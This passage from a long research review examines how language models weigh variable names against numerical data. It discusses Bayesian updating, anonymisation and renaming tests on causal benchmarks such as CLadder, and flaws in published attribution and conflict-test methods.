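| Median R², by number of examples | 0 | 5 | 10 | 25 | 50 | 100 |
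|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, anonymised names | −13.4 | 0.003 | 0.311 | 0.582 | 0.762 | 0.825 |
| Language models, correct names | −0.335 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.745 | 0.849 | 0.865 |
| Conventional models | – | −0.081 | 0.227 | 0.605 | 0.777 | 0.846 |

When the models had names but no data, they did worse than guessing the average. Even someone who knows how teeth differ needs a few measurements to predict a tooth's width in millimetres. With five examples, correct names raised the median R² by 0.343, and they helped in 93 of the 100 combinations of model and dataset. With 100 examples, the gain was only 0.04.

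We would expect the gain from a prior to shrink as data accumulates, and the gain from names fell from 0.343 with five examples to 0.04 with 100. This is partly because the models already scored 0.825 without names when they had 100 examples, which left little room to improve. With five examples, names removed about a third of the error the models made without them, and with 100 they removed a little under a quarter, though this comparison is rough because the scores are medians. So the names lost some of their value with more data, but less than the drop in the gain suggests.

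Contamination is unlikely to explain the results. Eleven of the datasets had never been public, and another six came out after the models' training ended, although three of those six continue transport records that go back years.

Three altered versions of the prompts, all with five examples, show what it is about names that helps.

| Names in the prompt | Gain in median R² over anonymised names |
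|---|---|
| Correct | 0.343 |
| Correct, but with rescaled values | 0.234 |
| Shuffled among the columns | 0.046 |
| Taken from an unrelated field | −0.063 |

For the rescaled version, the researchers multiplied or divided each column by its own undisclosed factor of between 5 and about 32, so that a tooth might appear to be 20 centimetres wide. Names still helped, so they must carry information beyond the usual size of each quantity. When the researchers shuffled the names, every input had the wrong name but the predicted quantity kept its correct one, which accounts for nearly all of the small gain that remained. Names from an unrelated field didn't help at all.

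The models needed each name to match its own numbers, a condition that Ma and colleagues call semantic grounding. If the models had only recognised the topic of a table, they would have done as well with shuffled names as with correct ones. The names also had to be informative, and the gain was among the smallest on three datasets whose columns were technical descriptors of molecules.

### Separating the names from the numbers

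The artificial tasks use 25 textbook formulas, each with two inputs that play different roles. One formula gives the sag of a beam that is supported at both ends and carries a weight in the middle. The sag is proportional to 1 / (width × depth³), where depth is the beam's thickness in the direction of bending. This is why a plank sags much less on its edge than it does lying flat.

Suppose that a beam 100 mm wide and 100 mm deep sags 1.6 mm. The test then works as follows.

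1. In every example, width and depth are equal. A beam of 100 by 100 mm sags 1.6 mm, and one of 200 by 200 mm sags 0.1 mm. These numbers would be the same if the two columns changed places, so they cannot reveal which input is the depth.
2. The questions use unequal inputs. By the formula, a beam 100 mm wide and 200 mm deep sags 0.2 mm, while one 200 mm wide and 100 mm deep sags 0.8 mm. To get these right, a model has to know which column is which, and only the names can tell it.
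3. In a second version of the prompt, the researchers exchange the two names and leave every number as it was. The two correct answers then change places.
4. In a third version, the inputs are called "first geometric dimension" and "second geometric dimension", so the model has no grounds for treating them differently.

Ma and colleagues summarised the answers with a relation score. They divided the model's prediction for one beam by its prediction for the beam with the two inputs exchanged, took the logarithm, and divided that by the logarithm of the same ratio calculated from the formula. In our example the true ratio is 0.2 / 0.8, or ¼. A model that predicts 0.2 and 0.8 scores +1. One that predicts 0.8 and 0.2 has the inputs' roles backwards and scores −1, and one that predicts 0.4 for both scores 0. Predictions of 0.3 and 0.6 differ in the right direction but by too small a ratio, and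 score 0.5.

For the beam, the median score across the five models was 0.95 with the original names, −0.82 with the names swapped and 0 with neutral labels. Scores on all 25 tasks were likewise positive, negative and roughly zero, in that order. The numbers in the three prompts were identical, so only the names can have caused the difference. This is stronger evidence than the comparison on real datasets that names guide predictions.

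For 12 of the formulas, the researchers then created a conflict test by replacing some of the five examples with ones that contradict the names. For instance, a prompt might list a sag of 0.49 mm for a beam 120 mm wide and 190 mm deep. The real formula gives 0.19 mm, and 0.49 mm is correct only if width and depth are swapped.

With names, the median score fell from 0.89 to −0.24 as the number of contradicting examples rose from zero to five. With neutral labels, it fell from 0 to −0.86. The models therefore followed the data in both cases, but the names kept the score from falling as low. Five contradicting examples with names had about as much effect as 2.4 with neutral labels. On the beam task alone, the names made less difference, and the score fell from 0.91 to −0.70, compared with −0.93 under neutral labels.

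The prior weight measures this resistance on a scale from 0, when the names have no effect on predictions, to 1, when the examples have none. It is the score with names minus the score without them, divided by 1 minus the score without them. With five contradicting examples, that is (−0.24 + 0.86) / (1 + 0.86), or about a third. Averaged over one to five contradicting examples, the prior weight was 0.43 across the five models, but it ranged from 0.04 for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 0.81 for Gemini 3 Flash. It also depended on the subject. For soil strength, predictions followed the names even when all five examples contradicted them.

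In a larger version, the prior weight fell towards 0 as the number of contradicting examples rose to 20. So the names delayed the models' response to the data but, in most tasks, did not prevent it.

A high prior weight can help when the data are uninformative. When none of the 20 examples could reveal the roles of the inputs, Gemini 3 Flash had an error of 17% and DeepSeek-V3.2 had an error of 46%. But a scientist whose measurements depart from the textbook would not want a model that discounts them, and Ma and colleagues suggest using a model with a low prior weight in such cases. DeepSeek-V3.2 would be a strange choice, though, because it also responded least to contradicting examples without names. Its low prior weight seems to reflect a weak grasp of the names more than responsiveness to data.

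### Does the revision follow Bayes' rule?

Bayes' rule determines how much evidence should change a belief. The new odds of the belief are the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the alternative is true.

Suppose that, based on the names, a model assigns the usual beam formula 20 times the probability of the one with width and depth exchanged. Suppose also that each contradicting example is twice as probable under the exchanged formula, and so halves the odds in favor of the usual one.

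| Contradicting examples | Odds for the relation the names suggest | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| 1 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 2 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 3 | 2.5 to 1 | 71% |
| 4 | 1.25 to 1 | 56% |
| 5 | 0.625 to 1 | 38% |

With names, it takes five examples to turn the odds against the usual formula. Without names, the odds start at 1 to 1, so one example is enough, and after five the odds are 32 to 1 against the formula.

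To compare such beliefs with a model's predictions, Ma and colleagues assume that each prediction is a blend of the two formulas, weighted by their probabilities. The relation score is then twice the probability minus 1. In our example, it would start at 0.90 and end at −0.23, close to the observed 0.89 and −0.24. The match is worse in between. After one contradicting example, our score would be 0.82, but the observed median was 0.56. One prior and one strength of evidence can hardly describe five models and 12 formulas, so the researchers estimated both separately for each model and formula.

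| Model | Prior weight | Typical prior probability of the relation the names suggest | Factor by which one example changes the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.81 | 0.92 | 1.52 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 1.58 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 0.29 | 0.72 | 1.22 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 1.07 |

They then checked whether estimates from prompts with at most five contradicting examples could predict results with 8 to 20. For every model except DeepSeek-V3.2, the correlation between predicted and observed prior weights was at least 0.87. This is weak evidence, because each correlation rests on only four points and any two steadily falling curves will correlate strongly. For individual formulas, the predicted relation scores were typically off by 0.26 to 0.58, on a scale that runs roughly from −1 to 1. A separate test of fit did not reject the Bayesian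 account for any model, but the account fitted DeepSeek-V3.2 worst.

The estimates also show that a model can follow a Bayesian pattern and still use evidence incorrectly. The contradicting examples were exact results of the exchanged formula, so anyone who fully trusted them would have stopped relying on the names after the first one. If one example changes the odds by a factor of only 1.5, the model either treats the examples as unreliable or fails to work out what they show. The second is probably a large part of the explanation, because the median score after one contradicting example was still 0 with neutral labels, where there was no prior to overcome.

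Coin flips allow a stricter test because the right answer can be calculated exactly. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025), in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, found that models often start with a biased belief about the coin but revise it roughly as Bayes' rule requires. In *BayesBench* (2026), models saw 100 flips one at a time and predicted the next. If all biases are equally likely at first, the correct probability of heads after h heads in t flips is (h + 1) / (t + 2), so 7 heads in 10 flips give 8/12, or 67%. The models' predictions usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models stayed too close to 50% and larger ones often became far too confident.

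In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) set a harder problem. They told models the probabilities of various test results for eight invented classes of protein, gave them results one by one, and asked how likely each class was. Without written reasoning, every model calculated this incorrectly, and after the last result gave the true class a probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an ideal reasoner did. With written reasoning, recent models came close to the exact answer, and Gemini 2.5 Pro could handle a version with no exact formula by writing code.

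These findings are consistent if models that answer without reasoning shift their beliefs in the right direction but by the wrong amount. Ma and colleagues estimated the size of each shift from the answers instead of checking it against a correct value. They also turned reasoning off for the beam and similar tasks, so their results describe quick answers. A model that reasons through the examples might need only one or two to override what the names suggest.

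Behaviour that fits Bayes' rule also does not show that a model calculates with probabilities. A model that copied the pattern of the examples most similar to the question would also drift towards contradicting examples as they became more common. Ma and colleagues accept that their evidence is behavioural and that only a study of a model's internal workings could reveal the mechanism.

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (Kawada and Kellis, 2026) is an example of such a study, on a different task. A model has to work out, say, 4 × 28 + 15, which is 127, while a calculator reports 137. On arithmetic, the models gave their initial preferences between answers only 0.20 to 0.65 of the weight that Bayes' rule requires. At a weight of 0.5, initial odds of 16 to 1 would count as only 4 to 1. Kawada and Kellis also altered the activity inside the networks to see what changed the answer.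 In a Llama model, they could detect a signal for whether a suggested answer was valid, but changing that signal barely changed the model's decision. If something similar holds for variable names, finding a "prior" inside a network would not be enough to show that the model uses it.

### When examples crowd out knowledge

On a rival account, examples can displace knowledge instead of adding to it. Jang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs*, tested GPT-5.2 on 60 problems that require a known formula, drawn from five sciences. In one, the model receives temperature readings from a cooling object and must predict when the object will reach a certain temperature. Half of the prompts also included ten solved examples, which the researchers generated with the same formula, so knowledge and data agreed completely.

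With the examples, GPT-5.2 more often fitted a trend to the numbers instead of deriving the answer. The share of answers it derived purely from a formula fell by 6 to 20 percentage points in every field. Its accuracy fell from 88% to 73% in economics and rose from 55% to 69% in geoscience. Accuracy also fell in economics and rose in geoscience for three other models.

Ma and colleagues reply that Bayesian updating would have this effect, because the prior counts for less as examples accumulate. That explains why a model would rely less on its knowledge, but not why it would do worse, since examples that agree with a correct belief should strengthen it. Accuracy also fell too suddenly for gradual updating. A single example lowered accuracy in economics to 76%, and 19 more lowered it by only about two more points.

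But the examples did not entirely displace the models' knowledge. Even with ten examples, 80% of the economics answers came purely from the formula. In geoscience, GPT-5.2 had often recalled the right formula but applied it with the wrong convention for its parameters, and the examples could reveal the right one. Among answers that still used the formula, accuracy rose from 54% to 72%, which suggests that the model combined its knowledge with the data. Most likely, models can combine the two but don't do so reliably, and a few examples may lead a model to interpolate when it would do better to calculate.

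### From predicting numbers to judging causes

Most of this evidence concerns numerical prediction, which requires only correlation. When Ma and colleagues added an instruction to consider causal relationships, the median R² with five examples changed by less than 0.001. The models may already have been using causal information, or it may not have mattered for the task.

Bayes' rule also implies that data will change some causal beliefs and not others. In the earlier table of 100 days, "rain causes wet streets" and "wet streets cause rain" fit the counts equally well, so the likelihood ratio between them is 1. If the odds based on the names are 20 to 1 that rain is the cause, they will still be 20 to 1 after 100 days or 10,000. A perfect Bayesian would therefore judge the direction entirely from the names, as would a model that had not looked at the data. Data can change the belief that two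 variables are linked at all and, with three or more variables, beliefs about the directions of arrows that meet in a collider.

Susanti and Färber tested the combination of names and data on causal graphs. They gave GPT-4 the variable names of three small networks, about lung disease (ASIA), cancer and a transport survey, alone or with 100 rows of data. A third prompt replaced the rows with correlation coefficients calculated from the same data.

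They asked their questions in two ways. Pairwise prompting asks about each pair of variables in turn, which takes 28 questions for the eight variables of ASIA. The breadth-first method, from *Efficient Causal Graph Discovery Using Large Language Models* (Jiralerspong, Chen and colleagues, 2024), has the model first pick out the variables that nothing else in the list influences, then the variables that each of these causes, and so on. The number of questions grows in proportion to the number of variables, whereas with pairwise prompting it grows with the square of that number.

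| F1 score | ASIA | Cancer | Survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairwise, names only | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Pairwise, with correlations | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.20 |
| Pairwise, with 100 rows | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Breadth-first, names only | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.50 |
| Breadth-first, with correlations | 0.88 | 0.72 | 0.45 |
| Breadth-first, with 100 rows | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The rows raised F1 in all six comparisons, by 0.04 to 0.11. The correlations helped on ASIA and cancer but hurt performance on the survey, where the pairwise score fell from 0.45 to 0.20. Susanti and Färber report an average gain of 0.035 from correlations, but the scores in their table give an average gain of about 0.005, compared with 0.075 for the rows. The correlations may have failed on the survey because categories such as occupation and means of transport have no natural order, so Pearson's coefficient means little for them.

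The gains from adding rows are weak evidence that models combine names with data. The true ASIA graph has only eight links, so getting one more or one fewer right changes F1 by roughly 0.1, and each score is an average over just four runs of a single model. Asking the questions breadth-first instead of in pairs improved the score on ASIA far more than adding data did. No test used scrambled rows, which would have shown whether GPT-4 was using the values or only answering differently because the prompt contained a table. Every prompt also used the real names, so the scores don't show how much of the graph GPT-4 could have found from the rows alone.

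## What a loss of accuracy without meaningful names shows

Researchers test how much a model gets from data alone by replacing meaningful names with meaningless ones and measuring the change in accuracy. Accuracy usually falls, and some researchers infer that the model was not using the data, or the causal structure that the question describes.

A fall in accuracy without meaningful names shows that the names were helping, but something else may have been helping too. The models that Ma and colleagues tested kept improving with more examples even without names, so they must have been using the numbers. A fall also doesn't always show a flaw in the model, because even a perfect reasoner would need the names to tell cause from effect in the rain table.

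### Four scores for names and data

Cai, Liu and Song (2024), in *Is Knowledge All Large Language Models Needed for Causal Reasoning?*, tried to measure separately how much names and data contribute to models' causal judgments. They asked five models, all now several generations old, to list the causal links in nine datasets. Each model received four versions of the prompt: one with names and data, one with the data under invented names such as "bryoto" and "nienet", one with names only, and one with neither.

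For each version, they calculated recall, the share of true links that the model found. This rate is written p(names, data) when the model has both sources, and ∅ replaces whatever is missing. The four attribution scores are differences between these rates. A conditional score measures what one source adds when the other is present, and a marginal score measures what a source adds on its own.

| Score | Formula | GPT-4 Turbo on Galton's data |
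|---|---|---|
| Conditional attribution of knowledge (CAK) | p(names, data) − p(∅, data) | 0.58 |
| Conditional attribution of data (CAD) | p(names, data) − p(names, ∅) | 0 |
| Marginal attribution of data (MAD) | p(∅, data) − p(∅, ∅) | 0.02 |
| Marginal attribution of knowledge (MAK) | p(names, ∅) − p(∅, ∅) | 0.60 |

The last column is for Francis Galton's records of family members' heights, which have 898 rows, four variables and three true causal links. GPT-4 Turbo seems to have ignored the data, since its knowledge scores were about 0.6 and its data scores were about zero.

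But we cannot work out the rates from the scores, because adding the same amount to all four rates leaves every score unchanged. The model might have found 60% of the links whenever it had names, 2% with data only and 0% with neither. Or it might have found 100%, 42% and 40%. The paper's appendix shows that the second set is correct.

| Share of true links found | Real names | Invented names |
|---|---|---|
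| With data | 1.00 | 0.42 |
| Without data | 1.00 | 0.40 |

Names alone gave a perfect score, so the highest possible conditional data score (CAD) was 1 − 1 = 0. A model would have scored 0 whether it analysed the heights flawlessly or ignored them. If names alone had given 0.60, the data could have added up to 0.40, and a CAD of 0 would have shown that the data added nothing.

Cai and colleagues also derive an equation, MAD − MAK = CAD − CAK, and say that it indicates the robustness of their method. But the equation holds by algebra for any four numbers, including wrong ones. The rate with neither source cancels on the left and the rate with both sources cancels on the right, so each side equals p(∅, data) − p(names, ∅), which here is 0.42 − 1, or −0.58. The equation also holds for GPT-3.5 on the same dataset, even though the published scores imply a rate of 0.38 with neither source and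 the appendix lists 0.15.

The ceiling explains the result for Galton's data, and GPT-4 Turbo was also within a point of a perfect score from names alone on two other datasets. It can't explain the results for the remaining six, where the model identified between 44% and 76% of the links from names alone. On those six, the conditional data score ranged from −0.13 to 0.20 and averaged about −0.02. The rows of numbers therefore seem to have added little for this model once it had the names, though the results varied a lot between the 15 repetitions.

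The marginal data score does not have a ceiling problem, since the names are missing from both prompts. On a dataset about altitude, temperature and similar variables, data raised the rate from 0.06 to 0.35, and Cai and colleagues conclude that models retain a limited ability to find causes from numbers alone. But the score's baseline is a problem. With neither names nor data, GPT-4 Turbo supposedly found 73% of the eight links in a dataset about cement. The reported spread is so wide that the model must have found all eight in about 11 of the 15 runs and none in the others, a pattern that guessing would be unlikely to produce. The paper also reports eight errors for each of those runs, the same number an empty graph would get. Perhaps the researchers scored empty answers inconsistently.

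The same doubt applies to Galton's data, where the baseline of 0.40 has the same all-or-nothing spread. If the true baseline were zero, the marginal data score would be 0.42 instead of 0.02. Even then, the model wouldn't be good at the task, because 80% of the links it reported from the data alone were false. Cai and colleagues noticed a habit that may partly explain the false links: without names, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 mostly answered that the first column causes the second, the second causes the third, and so on. They shuffled the columns between runs so that this habit would not favour the true graph.

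### Renaming the variables in a word problem

With datasets like these, removing the names can remove information that the data don't contain. CLadder, a benchmark Jin and colleagues released in 2023, avoids this problem. Its roughly 10,000 yes/no questions state the causal links and relevant probabilities in words, so a perfect reasoner could answer them without knowing what the variables represent.

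One of the questions is whether taking a drug increases the chance of freckles. Patients assigned the drug are more likely to take it than other patients (59% against 18%) and slightly less likely to have freckles (29% against 30%). If the assignment can affect freckles only through taking the drug, the answer is no. The answer would be the same if taking the drug and having freckles were called X1 and X2.

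Yu and Zhou (2026), in *Caliper*, used this property to test whether models reason from the structure of a question or from its vocabulary. Their program numbers the variables in order of appearance and replaces each name and its plural with X1, X2 and so on. It replaces the longest names first, so that "tar deposit" is replaced as a whole. It leaves numbers and causal words such as "increase" unchanged.

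They also replaced names in two sets of commonsense questions, CRASS and e-CARE. CRASS asks what would have happened if something had been different, and e-CARE asks for the likely cause or effect of an event. These questions have no list of variables, so the program replaced every noun. The table gives average accuracy for a group of small models (up to 14 billion parameters) and for nine larger ones.

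| Accuracy (%) | Small models, original | Small models, renamed | Larger models, original | Larger models, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLadder, observation | 50.8 | 51.2 | – | – |
| CLadder, intervention | 61.8 | 54.2 | 64.2 | 57.5 |
| CLadder, average effect only | 72.0 | 61.3 | – | – |
| CLadder, counterfactual | 56.0 | 53.4 | – | – |
| CRASS | 74.8 | 47.8 | 91.6 | 62.0 |
| e-CARE | 68.3 | 57.2 | 81.1 | 63.0 |

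Without meaningful names, the small models lost 7.6 percentage points of accuracy on intervention questions. They lost 10.7 points on the subset about average effects, which asks whether doing one thing makes another more likely. Yu and Zhou conclude that models asked in the standard way show little evidence of reasoning from causal structure when the names aren't meaningful.

The results are good evidence that names affect the models' answers. Without meaningful names, accuracy on intervention questions fell by 21 points for stories about vaccines and 12 for stories about smoking, subjects on which a model would have strong priors, but rose by 9 for stories about water. It is harder to tell whether the models also use structure.

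The first is that many of the scores were already close to chance, so renaming could hardly lower them. Yu and Zhou treat the unchanged accuracy on observation questions as a control. They reason that if renaming simply made questions harder to read, accuracy would have fallen on every type. But accuracy on these yes/no questions was 50.8%, about what guessing would get. Galton's data had the opposite problem, because the score had no room to rise.

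The other control has the same weakness. Some CLadder questions use nonsense words from the start, and renaming the variables in those made almost no difference. This isn't reassuring, because the models weren't answering those questions correctly before the renaming. One model answered "no" to every intervention question, another answered "yes" to 92% of them, and the other three scored near chance.

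### Answering in one word

The models also had to answer CLadder questions immediately. Yu and Zhou compared the probabilities that each model gave to "yes" and "no" as the first word of its reply. Suppose a question says that 40% of people smoke and that 60% of smokers and 20% of non-smokers have a cough, then asks whether a randomly chosen person is more likely than not to have a cough. The overall probability is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 36%, so the answer is no. A model that has to answer in one word can't write down these steps, so it may rely on associations with smoking learned in training instead.

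Yu and Zhou tried prompting the small models to work through the problem in steps, but limited each reply to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words). No usable answer appeared in 48% of the replies, perhaps because many were cut short. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model trained to reason before answering, lost 3.2 points on CLadder, about half the average loss of the nine larger models.

The difference in accuracy between ordinary and nonsense names is also small in a test that let models reason at length. In *CRAwDAD*, Vamosi (2025) ran two open models on all of CLadder and compared them with published results for GPT-4. Vamosi was testing whether models improve by debating each other, but only the scores before the debate are relevant here.

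| Accuracy on CLadder (%) | Ordinary names | Nonsense names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, answering directly | 62.3 | 63.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32-billion-parameter version) | 77.6 | 77.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 85.0 | 83.1 |

Qwen3-32B also got 94% of the observation questions right, the type on which the small models in *Caliper* scored at chance. The comparison is imperfect because the questions with nonsense names are not copies of the ones with ordinary names, and Vamosi told the models that answers might go against common sense, which may have made them rely less on names. Still, these scores are hard to reconcile with the idea that models can answer such questions only by recognising the words.

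### When renaming changes the question

A loss of accuracy also means little if the renamed question no longer has the same answer. Yu and Zhou give three examples of questions that a model answered correctly before renaming and incorrectly afterwards, and the renaming was faulty in at least two of them.

In the freckles question, the facts use "X1 X2" for the drug treatment and "X3" for freckles. But the question at the end is whether taking the assigned X1 increases the chance of X2, which is the second half of the phrase "drug treatment", not freckles. In the second example, people "drink coffee" in the facts, but the question is whether "X2 coffee" makes an alarm more likely to ring, because the program replaced "drinking" and not "drink". A reader has to guess that "X2 coffee" means drinking coffee.

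Yu and Zhou acknowledge some awkward grammar but argue that it can't be the main cause of the drop in accuracy, which varies so much with the type of question and the subject. However, they chose these three examples because the model's confidence fell the most on them, so the examples don't show how common such errors are. Checking a random sample of the renamed questions would show that.

Even correct replacement can remove information needed to answer commonsense questions. Suppose a question says someone left an ice cube in the sun and asks whether it melted or caught fire. With the nouns replaced, someone left X1 in X2, and either answer is possible. CLadder questions include the facts needed to answer them, whereas commonsense questions depend on the reader knowing things such as what ice is. The loss of 27 or 30 points on CRASS therefore shows only that the nouns contained information.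 Questions whose verbs give away the answer could still be answered, which may be why the larger models still got 62% right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Yu and Zhou scored the options in these two sets by the probability the model assigned to their wording. Replacing nouns with symbols changes how natural each option reads, so the scores can also change for reasons unrelated to causal reasoning.

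Privacy research has produced clear examples of the same problem. In *On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models*, Deußer, Hahnbück and colleagues (2026) used software that hides personal details to anonymize 11 benchmarks. In one question, the euro had traded at $1.36 yesterday and $1.40 today, and the model had to say what had happened to it. The software replaced both prices with placeholders, and the model answered that the euro had fallen. Without the prices, it could not have worked out the right answer. In a question about solar eclipses, the software hid "Earth" and "Sun" but left "Moon", and the model switched from the right answer to a wrong one. A careful reader could still answer that question, but only by working out which bodies the placeholders stood for.

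The way researchers anonymise a text also affects accuracy. On long reasoning puzzles, GPT-4o mini scored 0.73 with the original text and 0.70 when each person or place had its own consistent placeholder. It scored 0.52 when one generic marker replaced all the names. The consistent placeholders removed the names but preserved who did what, which is the information needed to solve the puzzles.

### When accuracy survives for the wrong reason

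Neither a drop in accuracy nor stable accuracy proves whether a model uses structure. Yu and Zhou found that with five solved examples in the prompt, Qwen2.5-14B got 72.2% of the renamed intervention questions right, compared with 64.0% of the originals without examples. It could have learned from the examples how to reason about causes, or just a trick for answering the questions.

Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that many CLadder questions about average effects can be answered with a shortcut, which is to compare the first two probabilities and check whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". The shortcut requires neither the names nor the causal graph, and it works even for some questions that list seven probabilities. A random forest, a conventional method that combines many simple decision rules, scored 87% across all question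 types after training on superficial features of the text.

Clarke and colleagues then removed the causal graph and the background conditions from the questions. The accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 points. When they instead removed probabilities needed to calculate the answer, accuracy fell further but stayed 11 to 21 points above chance. Current reasoning models often exceed 90% on CLadder, and the researchers argue that the models probably learned its patterns from copies of the benchmark in their training text.

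That would be a form of contamination that anonymising names cannot detect, because the patterns are in the numbers and the phrasing. This possibility also weakens the evidence from Vamosi, who notes that the two open models may have seen CLadder in training. Their steady accuracy shows that they don't need familiar words to answer these questions, but it doesn't show whether they worked out the answers from the causal graph.

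### Random names and stated causes

Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, avoid some of these difficulties by asking for judgments instead of right answers. They studied how people and models reason about colliders, and gave more than 20 models 11 tasks about two independent causes of a common effect, with stories about the economy, the weather or society. The models had to judge how likely one variable was, from 0 to 100, given the others. In the anonymised version, random ten-character strings such as "u8jzPde0Ig" replaced the variable names, but the prompt still stated which variables cause which.

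In the lawn example, suppose again that rain and the sprinkler each occur on half of all days, independently, and that either one always wets the grass. If the grass is wet, a good reasoner should put the probability of rain at 100% when the sprinkler is off but only 50% when it is on, because the sprinkler already explains the wet grass. Psychologists call this explaining away, and Dettki and colleagues measure it as the difference between the two probabilities, here 0.5. If the reasoner doesn't know whether the grass is wet, learning whether the sprinkler is on should not change the probability it gives to rain.

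People tend to get both parts wrong. In an earlier experiment, 48 students showed explaining away of only about 0.1 and let one cause influence their belief about the other even when they knew nothing about the effect. Most models showed much stronger explaining away and kept the two causes independent.

The effect of removing meaningful names depended on the model. Gemini 2.5 Pro responded nearly the same way whether the names were meaningful or random, and adding irrelevant sentences also changed its responses little. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was much less consistent when it answered directly, but became far more consistent when it reasoned step by step. Reasoning also made several other models more consistent, which supports the suspicion that the one-word answers in *Caliper* make models seem more dependent on names than they are.

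A model can't infer from random strings that two things are separate causes of a third. If it still explains away with such names, it must be getting the structure from the sentences that state it, or recognising a familiar type of problem from the form of those sentences. The study doesn't separate these possibilities, since every task used the same graph. It also doesn't measure accuracy, because the prompts don't give the frequency or strength of the causes, so many different probabilities could be reasonable. The students saw only meaningful names, so we don't know whether random strings would have affected their judgments more or less than the models'.

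### What a fair test requires

In a fair anonymisation test, accuracy with real names should be clearly above chance, so that anonymisation can lower it. The observation questions in *Caliper* don't meet this condition. If the test is also meant to measure what data add, accuracy from names alone should be clearly below 100%, so that data can raise it, which is not the case for Galton's data.

The renamed question must still have the answer that the researchers mark as correct. Researchers should give each variable its own label, use it consistently, and have people try to solve a sample of the renamed questions from the text alone. For a dataset, they should work out what the measurements can establish without names. If the data determine only a Markov equivalence class, a model should not lose marks for failing to pick the true graph within it.

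Renaming also changes the wording, and models can be sensitive to wording. When Clarke and colleagues deleted "hard" from "hard-working" in one CLadder question, GPT-5.2 went from answering correctly every time to almost never doing so. A test should therefore include a version that changes the words but not their meaning, such as "tobacco use" for "smoking", and try more than one set of meaningless labels. If accuracy falls as much with "tobacco use" as with "X1", the loss has little to do with meaning. The order of the columns should also vary, because models tend to treat columns on the left as causes of those on the right.

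Researchers should give models enough room to reason before answering, unless they only want to test quick answers. To guard against shortcuts, they should also delete information needed for the answer and check that accuracy falls to chance. Clarke and colleagues recommend comparing language models with a simple model trained on the same benchmark, which would show how accurate a model can be using only superficial patterns.

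Even a test that meets all these conditions mainly measures how much the names contribute. A more direct way to test whether a model uses the data is to keep the names meaningless and change the data. For example, a tester could give a model the rain table with the labels X1 and X2 and ask whether the two are correlated. The tester could then replace the counts of 40, 10, 10 and 40 with 25 in every cell, which makes the correlation zero, and ask again. A model that uses the numbers should change its answer.

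Testing whether a model can infer causal direction without meaningful names requires data that can reveal the direction. Researchers could generate three anonymised columns in which the first two are independent causes of the third, then generate a second dataset with the same labels in which the first column is the common effect of the other two. The correct causal arrows differ between the datasets, so a model that draws the same arrows for both is not getting them from the data, even if it does well with real names.

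## Which source prevails when names and data disagree

In a conflict test, the variable names point to one answer and the data to another, so a model's answer shows which it relied on. Ma and colleagues ran such a test on numerical predictions, using examples where a beam's width and depth had swapped roles. Conflict tests about causes are harder to build, and some published ones may contain no conflict.

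### What the data must be able to show

Suppose a tester swaps the labels "rain" and "wet street" in the table of 100 days and asks which causes the other. The counts still fit either direction, because a correlation alone doesn't show which variable is the cause. A model that answers "rain causes wet streets" is therefore right, regardless of how much it used the counts.

Mohsin, Bin Ather and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Should Semantic Priors Enter Partially-Identified Causal Discovery?* that when two opposite causal directions fit the data equally well, any rule that uses only the data must be wrong at least half the time for one of them.

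The researchers ran two algorithms on data from five benchmark networks to measure how much names help in practice. They then had Claude Opus 4.5 choose a direction for each link that the algorithms had left without an arrowhead. Even tossing a coin for these links raised F1, presumably because a link without an arrowhead can't count as a correct arrow. The model's choices raised F1 by 0.08 more than the coin tosses did. The networks include Asia and Sachs, which are famous enough that the model may have remembered some of the answers.

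A fair conflict test needs data that can rule out the causal direction the names suggest. For example, three columns labelled "wet grass", "sprinkler" and "rain" could hold numbers in which "wet grass" and "sprinkler" are independent of each other but both correlate with "rain". If there are no hidden causes and faithfulness holds, "rain" must be the common effect of the other two. A model that still draws an arrow from "rain" to "wet grass" is relying on the names instead of the data.

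Even here, the names might be a better guide than the data. A meteorologist who saw that table would suspect that someone had mixed up the column headings, not that wet lawns cause rain. The prompt should therefore make clear whether the model should answer from the data alone or also use background knowledge. The test should also check that the model can find the same kind of relation when the names don't contradict it. Otherwise, a failure may only mean that the model can't analyse the data.

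Real samples are often too noisy to establish causal direction. Mohsin and colleagues also examined arrows drawn by the algorithms that often flipped when the researchers resampled the rows. Of 285 directions that Claude proposed for such arrows, only 141 agreed with the majority of the resampled results. Accepting only the proposals that agreed gave an F1 0.01 to 0.02 lower than accepting proposals regardless of agreement, in all four combinations of algorithm and sample size. These small differences give no reason to prefer noisy data to names.

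### Reversed arrows

Cai and colleagues tried to create a conflict by reversing the causal order of the variables in their nine datasets. After the reversal, GPT-4 Turbo scored an F1 of 1 against the original graph and 0.13 against the reversed one on Galton's records of family heights. Its F1 against the original graph averaged 0.67 across all nine datasets, compared with 0.69 before the reversal. Cai and colleagues conclude that knowledge guides the models even when it contradicts the truth.

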